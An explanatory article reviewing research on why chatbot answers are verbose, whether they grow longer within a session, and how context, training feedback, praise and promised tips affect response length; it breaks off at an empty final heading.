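# Why AI chat sessions drift toward long answers, and how user feedback shapes response length

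## What verbosity, drift and feedback mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots often give longer answers than the question needs, and many users say that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. A common explanation is that people approve of long answers, companies train their models on that approval, and more approval during the conversation makes the answers longer still. There is good experimental evidence that this training lengthens answers, but whether answers grow steadily within a conversation is disputed.

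### Length and verbosity

Git is a program that records successive versions, called commits, of a project's files. Suppose a programmer makes a commit too early and asks a chatbot how to undo it. The chatbot could answer with a single line, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which takes the project's history back by one commit and leaves the files alone. It could also give a 300-word answer that starts with the same command and then covers the mixed and hard forms of reset, which Gupta compares with the soft form in *How to Undo the Last Commit Using Git Reset Command*. The longer answer would also cover the `--amend` option, which Git's *Undoing Things* recommends for a commit with a forgotten file or a botched message, and `git revert`, for a commit that has already gone to a shared server.

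Response length is the amount of visible text in one answer, measured in words, characters or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word). The second answer has 75 times as many words as the first. Verbosity is text beyond what the user needs for a particular request, so word count alone does not show whether either answer is verbose. A programmer who wanted only the command does not need 296 of the second answer's 300 words. But a programmer who has already sent the commit to colleagues needs the passage on `git revert`, and could cause trouble by following the one-line answer.

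Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test on much the same distinction. For each of 304 simple requests, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, and counted only the characters beyond it as excess. One request was for the git command that displays the state of the working directory, for which `git status` is a complete answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that command under a heading, then added a list of what the command displays, a sample of its output, and several variants with a sample of their own.

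Verbosity can't be judged from the text alone because it depends on the reader, which the phrase "typical user" obscures. The same 300 words about undoing a commit will be verbose for an expert but about right for a novice, who may not know what `HEAD~1` stands for or that a harsher form of the command exists. The bare request gives few clues about who is asking, so a reasonable answer can still turn out to be verbose. Borisov and colleagues dealt with this by revising or dropping every request on which their reviewers disagreed about the shortest sufficient answer, and they concede that there is no universal standard for response length. Their method works for requests with an obvious short answer, but for a request such as "help me plan my thesis", any measure of excess text would depend heavily on who wrote the reference answer.

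An answer can be long without being verbose. If a student asks for a complete proof of a theorem and gets three pages in which every step is necessary, the answer contains no excess. The same three pages would be nearly all excess if the student had asked only whether the theorem is true.

An answer can also fail by being too short. `git reset --hard HEAD~1` is another four-word command that undoes the last commit, but it overwrites the files in the working directory. According to Git's manual page, it may also overwrite untracked files. The page includes a warning against permanently removing commits that other people already have. Committed work can usually be recovered, but lost work that was never committed is "likely never to be seen again", according to Git's documentation. If a chatbot gives the hard command without a warning, its answer is bad even though it contains no excess text.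 A 300-word answer could omit the warning too, so an answer can be both verbose and incomplete, and shortening it helps only if the cut removes unnecessary words.

### What happens during a session

A session is a continuous conversation between a user and a model, and a turn is one user message and the model's answer. At every turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far, ending with the new message, and the model writes its answer from that. The answer then becomes part of what the model reads at the next turn. This is why a session feels to the user like talking to someone who remembers the earlier exchanges, even though OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also calls its interface stateless.

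The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: standing instructions from the company or the user, earlier messages, and the model's own earlier answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the model's training data. Long answers soon make up most of the context. If every user message takes 50 tokens and every answer takes 400, then at the tenth turn the model reads 4,100 tokens of conversation, of which 3,600 are its own answers. If each answer took 50 tokens instead, it would read 950, of which 450 would be its own.

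The model does not always reread everything. Some interfaces store the conversation on the company's servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, although OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in such a chain as input. Chat applications can drop the oldest messages when space runs out, and Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. A request for short answers made in the first message may therefore be missing from the context a few hours later, or remain only in the summary's wording.

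Anthropic allows developers to write the earlier answers in a conversation by hand, and the model continues from them as it would from its own. A researcher can therefore put long answers into one copy of a conversation and short answers into another, keep everything else the same, and compare what the model writes next.

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text, stay fixed throughout a chat session. A user who thanks a chatbot for a long answer therefore changes only the text that the model will read next. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as "largely static after their initial deployment" and notes that whatever a model picks up from its context is lost when the session ends. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* gives the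 same account. Both groups want to change this. Behrouz and colleagues propose a "sleep" phase in which a model would move recent material from its context into its weights, but ordinary chats don't work this way.

Many models also write out reasoning to work through a problem before they reply, and the interface may hide it, summarise it or show it in a separate panel. OpenAI lists reasoning tokens separately from output tokens when it explains how a request fills the available space. Anthropic bills its equivalent, "thinking", as output. Its newer models keep thinking from earlier turns in the context by default, while the interface removes it for older models. Response length excludes this reasoning and counts only the visible answer, as Borisov and colleagues do. A model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning and then reply with a one-line git command, so a developer who looked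 only at the bill might wrongly conclude that the answer was long.

### Length drift and changes of model

Length drift is a systematic change in response length from earlier to later turns of the same session. Responses can become longer or shorter, and longer responses are not necessarily verbose. If someone starts by asking about git commands and ends by asking for a comparison of two database designs, the answers will grow, but they may well contain no unnecessary sentences. To show that the conversation itself lengthens the answers, a researcher has to compare similar requests at different points in a session, or test the same request both at the start and after a long exchange.

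Users can easily mistake a change of model for drift. Companies replace the models behind their chatbots, and the new version may write more. Borisov and colleagues found that the typical amount of excess text differed by more than a factor of ten across 76 models. They sent each request without any earlier conversation, so drift can't have caused those differences. A complaint that a chatbot has become wordier since last spring is about model versions, so it needs different evidence from a complaint that answers have grown longer since this morning in the same chat, which may be about drift.

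### Two kinds of feedback, and two things it can measure

In-session feedback is what the user says in the conversation, such as "Great, thanks" or "shorter, please". It can affect later answers only as text in the context. Training feedback consists of ratings, comparisons or reactions that a company collects from people and uses to change a later version of the model. Clicking a thumbs-up button normally adds no text to the conversation, so it doesn't affect the model's next answer, though the company may use the click in training months later. A written reply can be both kinds of feedback if the company later trains on the transcript. Whether it does depends on the product and the user's settings. OpenAI, for instance, states that it does not train on data sent through its developer interface without explicit consent.

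Feedback given in a chat session can outlast the session without any training if it is stored as notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) connected models with fixed weights to an external memory. After each simulated banking conversation, the model was told whether it had succeeded and, in one version of the experiment, was given the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. It then wrote a short rule to the memory, which it could search for when the task came up again. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they measured task success, not response length. Still, the result shows that feedback can change a model's later behaviour substantially without changing its weights, as long as the model receives that feedback again as text.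 A chatbot that saves the note "this user likes detail" could carry a preference for long answers from one session to the next in the same way.

Feedback can also measure either approval or engagement. Approval is a person's judgement that an answer is good, which they may express through a rating, a choice between two answers or a word of thanks. Engagement is how much people use the system, measured in turns, time spent or return visits. In the git example, a correct one-line answer may please the programmer and end the conversation, while a muddled 300-word answer may lead to four more questions, which is more engagement but probably less approval. A company that trained its models toward approval would not necessarily get the same answers as one that trained them toward engagement. Evidence that people like a system's answers does not by itself show that they will keep using it.

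### The common explanation as four premises

Preference training adjusts a model toward answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) outlines its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict how much people will like an answer. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model's weights to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so any error in what the reward model has learned about people's preferences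 passes straight into the chat model. The choices can also come from people who aren't hired raters. One of the paper's experiments used visitors' votes on answers at a technical question site.

With these terms, the common explanation comes down to four premises.

1. People rate longer answers higher.
2. Training turns those ratings into longer default answers.
3. Earlier answers and user replies in the context keep length high or raise it.
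4. Answers therefore grow during a session.

People may reasonably rate a longer answer higher because it contains more of what they wanted. Length bias is the tendency of a rater, reward model or judge to favour the longer answer when quality is equal. If we know only that raters chose the longer answer more often, we can't tell which of the two was the cause.

If ratings do favour length and training passes this on to the model, that would explain a 300-word reply to the git question in the first turn, but not a tenth answer that is longer than the first, because the same weights produced both. Unless the company switches models halfway through, a systematic difference between the two has to come from the context, either the requests themselves or the text that has built up around them.

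The premise about the context combines a weaker claim, that long answers lead to more long answers, with a stronger one, that answers get longer as the session goes on. Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's own earlier answers, left in the context, on its next answer. If a model tends to match the length of its earlier answers, a session that opens with long answers will continue with them. The user may well find this tiresome, but the answers aren't getting longer. For that to happen, the model would have to keep exceeding the length of its earlier answers, or the user's replies would have to keep pushing the length up. The final premise needs one of these stronger effects. It is also the easiest of the four premises to check directly, since anyone with a set of transcripts can measure the answers turn by turn before investigating the cause.

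## Whether answers grow longer during a session

A researcher can look for length drift by averaging the lengths of all the first answers in a collection of transcripts, then all the second answers, and so on. These averages can rise even if answers don't grow longer within any session. Some sessions end sooner than others, so the later averages come from fewer sessions, and the answers in those sessions may have been long from the start.

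### How an average can rise without drift

Suppose a researcher has transcripts of 100 sessions. In 50 of them, every answer is 100 words long and the user leaves after five turns. In the other 50, every answer is 400 words long and the user leaves after ten turns. The average answer length is (50 × 100 + 50 × 400) ÷ 100 = 250 words for each of the first five turns, then 400 words for the next five, when only the sessions with long answers remain. A graph of these averages would show answers growing by 60%, even though answer length stayed constant within every session.

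This could easily happen, since people with quick questions may get short answers and leave, while people with complicated projects get long answers and stay. If the sessions with long answers ended first instead, the average would fall from 250 words to 100, which could hide real growth in the sessions that continued. To avoid both errors, researchers can calculate the change within each session before averaging, which gives zero in this example, or compare early and late turns only in sessions that lasted all ten turns. Even then, answers may grow because later requests call for longer ones.

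### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that answers grew longer in simulated conversations where the user gives an instruction one piece at a time. They took complete tasks from existing tests and split each one into pieces that carry a single element. In one task, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting in later messages.

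A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. At each turn it picks the piece that best fits the conversation so far and rephrases it without changing its content. It then checks whether the tested model's reply contains a complete attempt at a solution and, if so, extracts the attempt for a program to mark. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or no pieces are left. For comparison, Laban and Hayashi also gave the models each original task in a single message and, separately, all its pieces in one message as a bulleted list. They tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds and ran every combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

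They compared the lengths of four kinds of solution: Python programs, database queries, table captions and document summaries. The solutions from the two single-message versions were typically within 2–10% of each other in length. When the instruction came in pieces, the first attempt at a program, query or summary was about as long as a single-message solution, although the model had seen only part of the task. Later attempts were longer on average, and the final ones tended to be 20–300% longer than the single-message solutions. Laban and Hayashi call this "answer bloat". They suggest that the model fills the gaps in an incomplete instruction with guesses and doesn't fully remove them when the user supplies the real requirement, so each version contains material left over from the one before.

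Part of this rise could be a false trend. In the program and query tasks, a conversation stops as soon as an attempt is correct, so the model makes a fifth attempt only after it has failed or held back several times. Tasks that reach a fifth attempt are probably harder, and harder tasks tend to need longer solutions.

Another of their comparisons is less open to this objection because it includes only entirely correct solutions. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction came in pieces and 668 when it came in one message, a difference of 27%. Correct database queries averaged 129 characters against 113, a difference of 14%. The models solved fewer tasks when the instructions came in pieces. If they mostly failed the harder tasks, the remaining solutions should have been shorter, yet they were longer. The conversation itself therefore probably lengthened the solutions.

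These figures cover only the extracted solutions, which Laban and Hayashi chose to measure because the rest of a reply can contain varying amounts of unrelated text. The whole reply could get shorter even as the solution grows. If a model first wrote a 668-character program with 2,000 characters of explanation, and later an 850-character program with one line of explanation, the program would be longer but the whole reply would be less than half as long. Answer bloat is therefore good evidence that solutions can grow during a session, but it doesn't show that users see longer and longer messages.

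The simulated conversations are also tidier than real ones. Laban and Hayashi note that their simulated user never gives up in frustration, and that the last turn always completes the instruction. Their tasks are analytical and in English, so the results may not apply to creative writing. The strongest models tested include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

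### Requests to improve a draft

In Laban and Hayashi's simulation, the user adds information that the model needs. People also ask for improvements when they have no information to add. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested such requests with seven models and 38 research briefs, each with an objective and five to eight firm requirements. In one version, the model wrote a research proposal and the user pressed for improvements over six turns, with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". In a six-turn control version, the user said only "Continue." In a third version, the model wrote the proposal in a single turn. Both six-turn versions ended with a request for a full proposal in the single-turn format, so Kruthof could compare the final proposals.

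Proposals written under pressure to improve contained 14.6 methodological elements on average, compared with 9.7 in single-turn proposals. Kruthof also had other models judge, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far each proposal had grown beyond what the brief required. The average was 0.16 for single-turn proposals, 0.67 after repeated "Continue" messages and 1.65 after pressure to improve. The middle figure is not strictly comparable, because a different judge scored one of the seven models in that version. Still, the large gap suggests that extra turns alone expand a proposal a little, while requests for improvement expand it much more. The proposals grew even though every model had standing instructions to prefer minimal complexity.

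The user plainly asked for some of this growth. A model that adds a component when told "Add one more component" has followed the request, even if the result no longer fits the brief. Kruthof also found that proposals written under pressure were more complex than single-turn proposals of the same length. The experiment therefore shows that proposals gain components as the user keeps asking for improvements, but the answers need not grow longer at the same rate.

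Repeated revision doesn't necessarily make answers longer. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote the same passage at every turn and stayed within a limit of 100–130 words, but a small Llama model exceeded the limit on the second and third turns.

### Answers that are only a phrase

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, adapted the piece-by-piece method to questions about pictures and got the opposite result. They split each question into three to six pieces and, in other versions of the experiment, split the picture into layers, with the background in one and individual objects in others. They gave the material to thirteen models over several turns. When the question came in pieces, the average length of an attempted answer fell from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth. Attempts also got shorter when the picture came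 in layers.

But the attempts never became as short as the answers to complete questions. When a model received the whole question at once, its answer averaged 18 characters. The first attempt at a question given in pieces was almost five times as long, and the tenth was three times as long. Teja and colleagues conclude that a model with only part of a question "pads immediately rather than gradually". A user who compared only the tenth attempt with a single-turn answer might suspect drift, even though the difference was largest on the first attempt.

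The instructions probably affected these lengths. Teja and colleagues told the models in the multi-turn conversations to reply with either a short phrase or one clarifying question, so answers had little room to grow. The single-turn prompt was worded differently and asked only for the answer, which may explain part of the jump from 18 to 86 characters.

The fall from 86 to 57 may also be partly due to which conversations lasted. A question has at most six pieces, so a conversation with ten attempts must be unusual. But Teja and colleagues let each conversation continue after a correct answer. Unlike in Laban and Hayashi's program and query tasks, easy questions therefore did not drop out of the later averages as soon as the model solved them.

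The two results are compatible because the outputs differ. A Python program can still work if it keeps a function that the model wrote based on a wrong guess. But if the task is to name one object in a picture, and the model says "a man" before the user clarifies that they mean the thing in front of the man, the model has to replace that phrase.

### Ordinary conversations

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday use than tests in which the question arrives in fragments. It covers 2,155 conversations between 1,058 real users and 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The participants chose their own tasks, such as planning a trip or a week's meals. As they chatted, they wrote private notes on why they had sent each message and what they thought of each answer.

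The average answer length ranged from about 480 to 810 tokens across turns. It was slightly lower late in the conversations, at about 480 tokens for the tenth answer (turn 20 in the paper, because Jin and colleagues count every message as a turn). Answer length varied far more between conversations at the same turn. The range within one standard deviation of the average ran from near zero to well over 2,000 tokens at every turn. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against reading the differences between turns as a strong trend, and describe answer length as "only weakly dependent on turn position".

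This is the most realistic of the measurements, and it doesn't support the idea that answers steadily grow, but it could still miss some growth. Participants had ten minutes for each task, and the median conversation had eight messages, four of them answers. Long answers take longer to read, so a participant with a wordy model would probably have time for fewer turns. The late averages may then include a larger share of conversations with short answers, which would lower them, as in the reversed version of the 100-session example. Jin and colleagues have released the conversations with the model's name and the time of each message, so other researchers could check this by calculating the change in answer length within each conversation.

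Only 2.9% of the participants' messages asked the model to try again or revise its work, while about 57% extended or built on the previous task. Someone planning a trip might ask about flights, then hotels, then restaurants, and each answer could be about as long as the last. If answers grow mainly when a model keeps revising the same work, they had few opportunities to grow in these conversations.

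The private notes suggest how a user could come to feel that answers are getting longer when they aren't. One participant, who wanted to learn to play classical music and jazz, thought the first answer gave "a little too much information". After the third answer, the participant noted "a bit too many bullet points in each answer", but said nothing about it in the next message. The irritation had begun with the first answer, but someone with this experience might later write on a forum that the chatbot had become too wordy as the conversation went on.

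Forum complaints are useful reports of what a long session feels like, but they seldom include word counts, and people whose sessions went well have little reason to post. Some complaints are also about the quality of answers rather than their length. Laban and Hayashi cite a forum thread in which users of the coding tool Cursor recommend starting new conversations "whenever they can" to get better answers, which isn't evidence that the answers had grown longer.

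### Spoken conversations

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that listen and reply aloud, using dialogues of three turns. It scored each reply's content density, which is how much new information the reply contains relative to its length. For OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, density fell from 98.8 on the first turn to 92.4 on the second and 77.5 on the third. Du and colleagues report that later replies contained more tokens but proportionally less new information, and they conclude that models keep a conversation coherent by talking for longer.

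The models' decline is less striking because the human speakers' density also fell, from 81.3 to 75.3 and then 69.6, a drop of 11.7 points. Five of the ten models dropped by more than this and five by less. Speakers of any kind may have less to add as a conversation goes on, and they often need to refer back to what they have already said. Density can also fall without replies getting longer, if they repeat more of the earlier conversation. The scores are better evidence of repetition than of length drift, and three turns are too few to show whether any growth would continue.

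### Which sessions show growth

The evidence that answers grow longer is strongest when each answer revises the same piece of work and the user keeps adding requirements or asking for improvements. For example, a program that someone spends an afternoon refining with a chatbot is likely to accumulate unnecessary code. There is little evidence that answers grow longer when the user asks separate questions in one chat, such as ten questions about git.

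When a product grows, some or all of the growth may be necessary. Laban and Hayashi also gave models a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time and instructed them to translate everything received so far at each turn. The fifth answer has to cover ten sentences and the first only two, so the fifth should be about five times as long even if it contains no unnecessary words. To separate necessary growth from bloat, a researcher has to compare the last version with one that the model writes from the complete instruction in a single turn, as Laban and Hayashi did for programs and queries.

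Ordinary chats have not been tested as directly, because none of these experiments put the same everyday question to the same model at the start of a chat and again after a long exchange on other matters, then measured the whole reply. A small drift in ordinary chats therefore remains possible. But an increase large enough for most users to notice within ten turns would be hard to reconcile with the flat averages that Jin and colleagues found. When the tenth answer in an ordinary chat is too long, it is more likely that the answers were too long from the start than that they grew.

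## How the conversation so far shapes the next answer

A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so the conversation can change the length of the next answer only through the text in the model's input. That text includes the model's earlier answers and the user's messages, and the two can have opposite effects on length.

### How earlier text affects length

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, including a marker that ends the answer, and the software picks one. These probabilities depend on everything in the context. If the context contains five answers that each opened with a heading, went through a bulleted list and closed with an offer of more help, the next answer is likely to open with a heading too, and the end marker is unlikely to come before the list and the offer. If the context contains five one-line answers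 instead, the end marker becomes likely after one line. This happens even if the model was never rewarded for it, because it learned from text in which documents tend to continue as they began.

Models can also match the length of the other speaker's turns. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models take over one speaker's part in radio interviews, film scripts and everyday dialogues. They scored each reply as 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a is the length of the reply and b is the length of the turn before it. A reply of equal length scores 1, and a 30-word reply to a ten-word turn scores 0.5. The models matched length significantly better than randomly chosen lines did in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection. In 30 of the 48, they also matched it better than the original human speakers did.

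Chatbots don't match their users' length this closely. A 300-word answer to a ten-word question scores only 0.06. Blevins and colleagues found that models given extra training to follow instructions generally adapted less to the conversation than models without it. Typing short messages is therefore probably a weak way to get short answers.

### Replacing earlier answers with summaries

The best evidence on self-conditioning and length comes from Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, on subjects such as coding, science, business and creative writing. Of these, 200 came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools conversations with several chatbots. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B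 and GPT-OSS-20B. From the second turn onward, each model answered the user's message with five different versions of the context:

- the whole conversation;
- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier answer;
- all the user's messages, with only a placeholder in place of each earlier answer;
- the previous exchange and the new message;
- the new message alone.

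When the models were given one-sentence summaries instead of the whole conversation, the median response was roughly 25% shorter. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the shorter answers comparable in quality for three of the four models, and found that they stayed on topic about as well for all four. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with the quality rating in 74.

One conversation shows how an old answer can lengthen a new one. A user asked why a method for training neural networks divides by a certain quantity, then asked whether this would slow the network down when it was far from the right solution. Given the whole conversation, the model wrote 11,153 characters and listed eight benefits of the division, most of which answered the earlier question again. Given summaries instead, it wrote 3,754 characters and kept to the new question. Huang and colleagues chose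 this example from cases where the judge preferred the summary version, so a cut of two-thirds isn't typical.

The experiment changes more than the length of the earlier answers. A one-sentence summary also removes most of their content, wording and formatting, and makes the assistant look very terse. The next answer might be shorter because the model has less to repeat, or because it imitates the short turns. To separate these explanations, a researcher could write a concise 100-word version and a padded 400-word version of each earlier answer, with the same facts in both, and compare the lengths of the next answers.

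A 25% drop would shorten a 400-word answer only to 300 words. If models simply matched the length of their earlier answers, a history of one-sentence answers would lead to another one-sentence answer. Most of the length therefore seems to come from the request and the model's training, and a smaller part from the earlier answers.

Some design details make the 25% figure less certain. The earlier answers came from the original chat logs, so other models had written most or all of them. In a separate run, Huang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier answers, but they tested only the other shortened contexts, not the summaries. In the main run, the judge read the open models' reasoning along with their final answers, so the length figure may include reasoning. Two of the models also had low output limits (1,024 tokens for Qwen3-4B and 2,048 for GPT-OSS-20B). If answers reached the limit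 in both versions, the experiment would have missed some of the difference.

The comparison is also between two versions of the same turn, so it can't show whether the effect grows during a session.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts and habits of style that carry over from a model's earlier answers into later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for it in 729 answers that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%) in 59 conversations. Most of the flagged answers repeated faulty code or a false claim, or followed the plan of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something else. In one example from a different model, a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on the tutorial it had just written on Python functions, and it wrote another tutorial instead.

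This kind of pollution can add unnecessary text, but it mainly affects content. Only six of the 104 flagged answers were in the category for wordy reasoning or stylistic habits that a model repeats or amplifies.

Huang and colleagues give one striking example of growth. A user asked Qwen3-4B what a program for storing recipes should include, and the model's reasoning listed about 30 items beginning with "Also". Two turns later, when the user asked about reviews and scores, the reasoning listed more than 50 such items, and the response was about 800 words long and largely redundant. When the same model couldn't see its earlier answers, it gave a compact list. This escalation fits the common explanation, but it is a single chosen case from a small model, and most of the growth was in the reasoning.

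To test whether a long context causes such problems whatever it contains, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier answers in each conversation with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the checker found no pollution in any of the 96 new answers. The content of the earlier answers evidently matters, not just their length. But the test partly guaranteed this result, because replacing the earlier answers also removed the mistakes that the model could have repeated. The test also measured pollution, not length, so it doesn't show whether long but irrelevant earlier answers would keep new answers long.

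In the simulated conversations where the instruction arrives in pieces, Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction several times and compared the runs with the shortest and longest average responses. On five of the six tasks, the runs with short responses scored 10–50% higher. Long responses may have left more wrong guesses in the context for the model to build on. Poor performance could also have caused the longer responses, since a model may write more when it is struggling with a task.

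### Whether the influence builds up

Most of the evidence on self-conditioning suggests that models repeat their earlier answers rather than write longer ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) compared the last answer in a conversation with the one before it and found that the two usually had very similar meanings, whether the earlier conversation had been good or bad. A model that stays this close to its previous answer will tend to write answers of about the same length.

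Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. In the English ones, ChatGPT adapted its use of small grammatical words, such as pronouns and articles, to the user's last message about twice as much as users adapted theirs to ChatGPT. This mirroring did not consistently strengthen or weaken over the conversation. The study covered older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured only wording. If length behaves the same way, the context would affect it early in a session and the effect would then stay about the same.

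Other experiments suggest that the influence of earlier text can grow. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents, which are models that take a series of actions toward a goal, stuck more closely to their earlier behaviour when they could see more of their history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carrying out long series of simple steps made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context weakened this effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the same work found the effect in both large and small models, and that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

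Mistakes can multiply because each one makes another more likely, but answers don't necessarily grow longer in the same way. A model that copies its 300-word answers more and more closely will keep writing 300-word answers. Reasoning doesn't seem to remove the conversation's effect on length, since all four models in the summary experiment were reasoning models.

### When the user asks for more

Some answers get longer because the user wants them to. In the conversations Jin and colleagues collected, 57% of all user messages extended the previous task. Opening requests, which can't extend anything, made up 25.2% of messages, so the share among follow-up messages was about three-quarters. It also rose as conversations went on.

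Users can extend a task without asking for a longer answer. If someone planning a trip writes "now add a packing list to the plan", an answer that repeats the whole plan has to be longer than the last one, but a question about a new part of the trip needs no extra length. The 57% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often users asked for more of the same thing, and the real share is probably much lower.

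A request for more doesn't necessarily mean that the user liked the last answer. In one of the conversations, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference and got a standard checklist. In a private note, the traveller called it generic and complained that it ignored the conference. This disappointment led the traveller to ask for a structured breakdown, but the traveller didn't mention it in the request. Someone who read only the messages might conclude that the traveller liked the first answer and wanted more like it.

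### Thanks, praise and complaints

Messages such as "thank you for your help" often come at the end of a successful exchange, according to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT logs. There is then often no later answer for the thanks to influence. When the conversation does continue, the thanks usually comes with a new request, which is likely to affect the length of the next answer much more than the thanks does.

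Praise can also contain an instruction. A user who writes "I love how detailed this is" tells the model what to do next time, whereas "Great, thanks" doesn't specify what was good. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 32% of participants praised detail at some point and 12% praised brevity. If models act on comments like these, praise may lengthen answers more often than it shortens them. The cause would be the stated preference for detail, though, so asking for detail without praise could have the same effect.

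To test whether approval itself lengthens answers, a researcher would have to add or remove a neutral compliment and keep everything else the same. Searches of the literature found no such experiment. The two closest studies changed the tone of a request and had opposing results.

Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested politeness with 15,961 opening messages from WildChat. GPT-4-Turbo labeled each message as polite or not and rewrote it in the other tone, changing "Write a critique" to "Could you please write a critique", for example. It then answered both versions. The polite messages got slightly shorter answers, averaging 483 tokens against 496. After adjusting for message length, Alavi and colleagues estimated the difference at about 14 tokens, or 3%. In a separate test, 401 people rated a sample of the answers, and their ratings showed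 no significant difference in quality.

This doesn't show that rudeness makes answers longer, because the experiment counted every message without signs of politeness as "non-polite", including ordinary neutral requests. The effect was also roughly a thirteenth the size of the difference between tasks, where requests to generate text got answers about 190 tokens longer than requests to classify something. The result counts against the idea that any friendly wording makes a model write more. But "please" in an opening message isn't approval of an earlier answer, so the experiment can't establish how praise later in a conversation affects length.

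In *Prompt Sentiment*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) gave five chatbots positive, neutral and negative versions of 500 prompts. For essays and blog-style texts, the positive versions led to answers 8.1% longer than the neutral ones, and the negative versions to answers 17.6% shorter. But their examples change the question as well as the tone. The neutral version of one prompt asks for a discussion of economic policies in 2024, the positive one asks how the policies have succeeded, and the negative one asks why they are failing. None of these praises or criticises the chatbot. The models were also early ones, such as Claude 1.3 and Llama 2. The study is therefore weak evidence that praising a chatbot or being pleasant to it leads to longer answers.

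How a complaint affects the length of the next answer depends on what it's about. A user who says "too long" is asking for fewer words, but "that's wrong" may lead to an apology, a corrected answer and an explanation of the mistake, which can easily be longer than the original. Answers can also grow while the user is dissatisfied. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support with a simulated user, one model's replies grew from 78 characters on the first turn to 161 on the eighth before any special training. The paper links this to the simulated user becoming more difficult or upset. The replies were still only a few lines long, and the user's distress rose along with the turn number, so it is hard to separate their effects.

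A user who complains about length may also find the next answer too long. The request for brevity is one short message, while the context may contain thousands of words in the old style. In the pollution test, GPT-5.2 sometimes followed its earlier answers over a new instruction, and the same can probably happen with instructions about length.

### Promised rewards

In late 2023, a programmer called Theia Vogel tested whether offering ChatGPT a tip would improve its answers, as Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*. Vogel used a single request, for the code of a simple image-recognition network, and added in different versions that there would be no tip, a $20 tip or a $200 tip for a perfect solution. According to CryptoRank, answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with the no-tip version.

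The result spread widely, but each figure was an average of only five answers, according to Superhuman's *What happens when you give ChatGPT money*. A chatbot's answers to the same request can differ quite a bit in length, so one or two unusually long ones could have produced much of the difference. The phrase "perfect solution" may also have affected length, because it was a request for a better answer on top of the promise of money.

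A blogger later ran a larger test, asking GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters. The blogger collected 100 stories for each of a range of offers and threats, from a $500 tip to world peace. A $1,000 tip produced longer stories on average, but the $500 and $100,000 offers brought the lengths closer to the target. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, and the blogger called the results inconclusive. The length instruction had a much larger effect than any of the offers. Without it, the stories averaged 1,834 characters.

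More recent evidence suggests that offers of money do little for performance. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared several models' accuracy with and without a promised payment. With the promise, the same model often did better on one task and worse on another, with no clear pattern. The study measured accuracy, so the promise could still have a small effect on length. A promise of money is also a poor stand-in for praise, because it comes before the answer and sets a condition for it.

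### The same praise after a short and a long answer

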